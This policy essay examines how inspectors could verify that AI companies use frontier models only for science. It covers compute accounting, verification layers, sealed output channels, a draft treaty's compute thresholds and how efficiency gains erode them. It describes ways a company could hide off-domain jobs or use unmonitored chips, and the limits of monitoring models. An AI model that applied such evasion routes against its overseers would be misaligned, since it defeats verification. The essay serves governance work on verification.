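The calculation assumes that the records include every job and describe what actually ran. If the company omits its off-domain jobs, a sample of any size will miss them. Inspectors could test the records by re-running some jobs on trusted chips, since the same model with the same input and settings should give a matching answer.

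They could also check whether the company has accounted for all its computing time. For example, 10,000 chips provide 1.68 million chip-hours in a week. If the declared jobs and idle time come to only 1.5 million, the company would have to explain the other 180,000. Power meters would give a separate estimate of how heavily the chips had been used.

All this covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around nearly any restriction on AI research by using chips that nobody effectively monitors. A company could get around a science-only rule in the same way.

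### Why a subject is harder to check than a quantity

An inspector can estimate how much computing a company has done without understanding the computations. Each chip has a maximum speed, so the number of chips and the time they ran set an upper limit on the total. Training also looks different from ordinary use because the chips exchange much more data. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections between chips enough to prevent large-scale training while still letting people use finished models.

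An inspector has to look at the content of a model's work to tell science from business. If a model spends an hour searching for a proof and the next hour drafting loan agreements, the same chips do much the same arithmetic and use about the same amount of power in both hours.

Even the content of a request may not show whether it is for science. An airline can write its crew schedule as an optimisation problem, with symbols for the pilots and flights, and a mathematician might study the same problem for its own sake. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need to know who asked and what they did with the answer.

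Companies have good reasons to keep this content private, since it may include unpublished discoveries, patients' records or the methods behind their next model. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed the redactions, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

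In some fields, inspection could itself be dangerous. An inspector who reviewed the encryption findings that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret might learn how to attack systems still in use. Few governments would show such work to an inspector from a rival country.

Confidential Computing might also help. A classifier that both sides had agreed on could read the jobs in a protected environment and release only the number that seemed off-domain. But they would have to trust the classifier, and somebody would still need to read the flagged jobs to find out which ones broke the rule.

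Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, which could support one another. The table applies them to a science-only rule.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, code and data each job used | Needs much better security, and perhaps new chips |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the jobs match the company's declarations | Needs new devices that both sides have examined |
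| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared jobs account for the chips' activity, but not their subject | Needs more research, and small jobs could fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What a project is really for | Could start soon, but depends on someone coming forward |
| Interviews with staff | What a project is really for | Could start soon, but people may lie successfully |
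| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and undisclosed customers | Already exists, but other countries may not trust the findings |

The verification layers that depend on people are the closest to ready and the best suited to revealing a project's purpose. Commercial use needs customers, contracts and sales staff, and it brings in money. A company that secretly sold $1 billion of forbidden services would have to hide the income from its accountants and the tax authorities. Financial audits could therefore be one of the cheapest ways to enforce a science-only rule. They would not catch a government that used a research model for spying, or a company that used one to plan its own strategy, because neither use would bring in money.

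*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready for use in a treaty. Countries that wanted to pause training today would probably have to shut down data centres and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. This would not work for a science-only rule, because the scientists need the chips to keep running.

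A specialised model would make inspection much easier. If the chips are allowed to run only AlphaFold, the inspector has to confirm which model is running but doesn't have to read the jobs, because AlphaFold can't do unrelated work such as drafting a loan agreement. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes two checks that might confirm which model is running. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the computations, or the operator could supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation followed the stated rules without revealing private details. Neither check would show what people were using a general-purpose model for.

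### What leaves the building

Inspectors can also avoid reading the jobs if the facility has a very narrow way out. Suppose a sealed laboratory may release only theorems whose proofs a proof checker has accepted. The inspection could then concentrate on the exit:

1. Inspectors confirm that the facility has a single outgoing connection.
2. They and the operator agree on the program that controls it, and regularly confirm that nobody has changed it.
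3. The program releases whatever passes the check and keeps a copy.
4. Inspectors compare the copies with the total amount of data that has left.

A bank could not run its customer service through such an exit, however capable the model inside was. A large public product would also be detectable from the amount of data alone. If each of the 4 billion daily answers in the earlier example were 3,000 bytes, the product would send about 12 terabytes a day. The Riemann proof's 17 million lines, at 40 characters each, come to 680 megabytes, which the product would send in five seconds.

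Monitoring what leaves the laboratory is less useful if off-domain work can stay inside. A company could use its model to plan its own strategy, or to design a stronger model that it kept in the building. Staff can also leave with what they remember reading. Measuring how much data leaves would not be enough if the laboratory could release ordinary text, because valuable advice can fit in a few sentences.

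Drug candidates and scientific papers need an output channel that lets more information through, and reviewers would have to judge each one. Reviewing them is still a much smaller task than inspecting the computing jobs, because a laboratory may run millions of jobs and release 100 papers. Secrecy is also less of a problem, since the laboratory already intends to publish the papers.

Proof checkers and controlled network connections both work today. No company has yet used them to run a frontier AI laboratory under outside inspection, but this approach needs less new technology than monitoring every job.

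### A draft treaty with exceptions for specialised AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI set out a draft treaty for a worldwide halt to more capable general AI, which they want the United States and China to lead. The treaty's thresholds are best guesses that they expect negotiators to revise.

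The draft would not restrict training runs below 10^22 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to declare the code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It would ban larger runs, and it would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

Some scientific models would exceed these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations and would have needed permission. The largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA, took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would ban it unless it received an exception.

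A technical body could grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other activities that its director considered safe. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. An exception could let a specialised model exceed 10^24 operations under supervision, so the draft could permit scientific AI more powerful than today's.

The draft also encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. It restricts research on better AI chips and on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions therefore depend on whether the work brings superintelligence closer, not on its field. AlphaFold would probably be permitted, but a STEM AI that reasoned well across every science might not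 be, because its training methods could also improve general AI.

In one respect, the draft is almost the opposite of science-first use. Banks could keep using today's general-purpose models, but a laboratory could not train a much better one, even if only physicists would use it.

To enforce this, countries would move their AI chips to declared sites, except for clusters no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and re-run declared jobs. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

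Under the draft, the research restrictions would be checked by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Some auditors would go to projects that are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. This is the closest the draft comes to inspecting a domain, and it relies on people who can follow the science.

The draft focuses on training because it is much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think existing models could clearly do work that would bring superintelligence much closer. That view is harder to defend now that an OpenAI model has devised a training method that other people adopted. Scher and colleagues also warned that monitoring what models do would get harder as the models improved, and might become impossible.

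### How progress erodes limits on computing

A fixed limit on computing weakens as training methods improve, as Aguirre accepts about his own caps. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a tenth of the total computation that Aguirre would allow. These included some models that advanced the frontier.

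*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

More generally, if the requirement starts at *C* operations and falls by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches a limit *L* after

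ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*g*) years.

The table starts from 10^26 operations. It includes a slower rate, threefold a year, which Scher and colleagues take from earlier research.

| Limit in operations | Use of the limit | Time to reach it at threefold a year | Time to reach it at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft treaty | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
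| 10^22 | Monitoring in the draft treaty | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

At the faster rate, a developer could match many of 2026's Claude models with 10^24 operations by mid-2029. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft would leave unmonitored, could perform that many operations in about two years. Progress may not continue so steadily, and a method that saves computation in a huge training run may save less in a small one. The draft also restricts research on better training methods to slow this progress.

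Cheaper hardware also makes verification harder. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a given model from $100 million to about $13 million in one year and $1.6 million in two. Inspectors would then have to watch many more organisations, any of which could train a general-purpose model and use it for business.

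Regulators could lower their training-compute thresholds. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

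Measuring ability directly is also difficult. Kaplan points out that perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests, leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Even a perfect measure of ability would not show whether people were using a model for physics or banking.

### What governments can inspect now

No existing arrangement was built to check that companies use AI only for science. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. It also protects whistleblowers, who could help expose forbidden work. But the law doesn't put inspectors in data centres, and its main threshold is 10^26 operations used to train a model. McCandlish says relying on this threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

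Federal testing of new models before release is formally voluntary. It can help officials judge what a model can do, but it doesn't give them a continuous record of what people use it for.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can demand documents about such a model and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission could learn a good deal this way about a model's training and abilities, but much less about the jobs a company runs every day. The Act also exempts AI that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research, so a model reserved for science might escape the inspections needed to confirm how it is used.

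Companies sometimes offer more access than the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing and says that its outside evaluators will verify such figures. This comes closer to continuous inspection than anything American or European rules provide. However, the figures separate AI research from other uses and don't distinguish science from business. The arrangement is also voluntary, so the company can end it whenever it wants.

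No international body has the right to enter a data centre and examine the computing jobs it runs. National AI safety institutes test models together, but they depend on governments and companies to cooperate. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites, and its inspectors can measure and account for nuclear material. Inspectors enforcing a science-only rule would often have to find out what another country's scientists were asking an AI to do.
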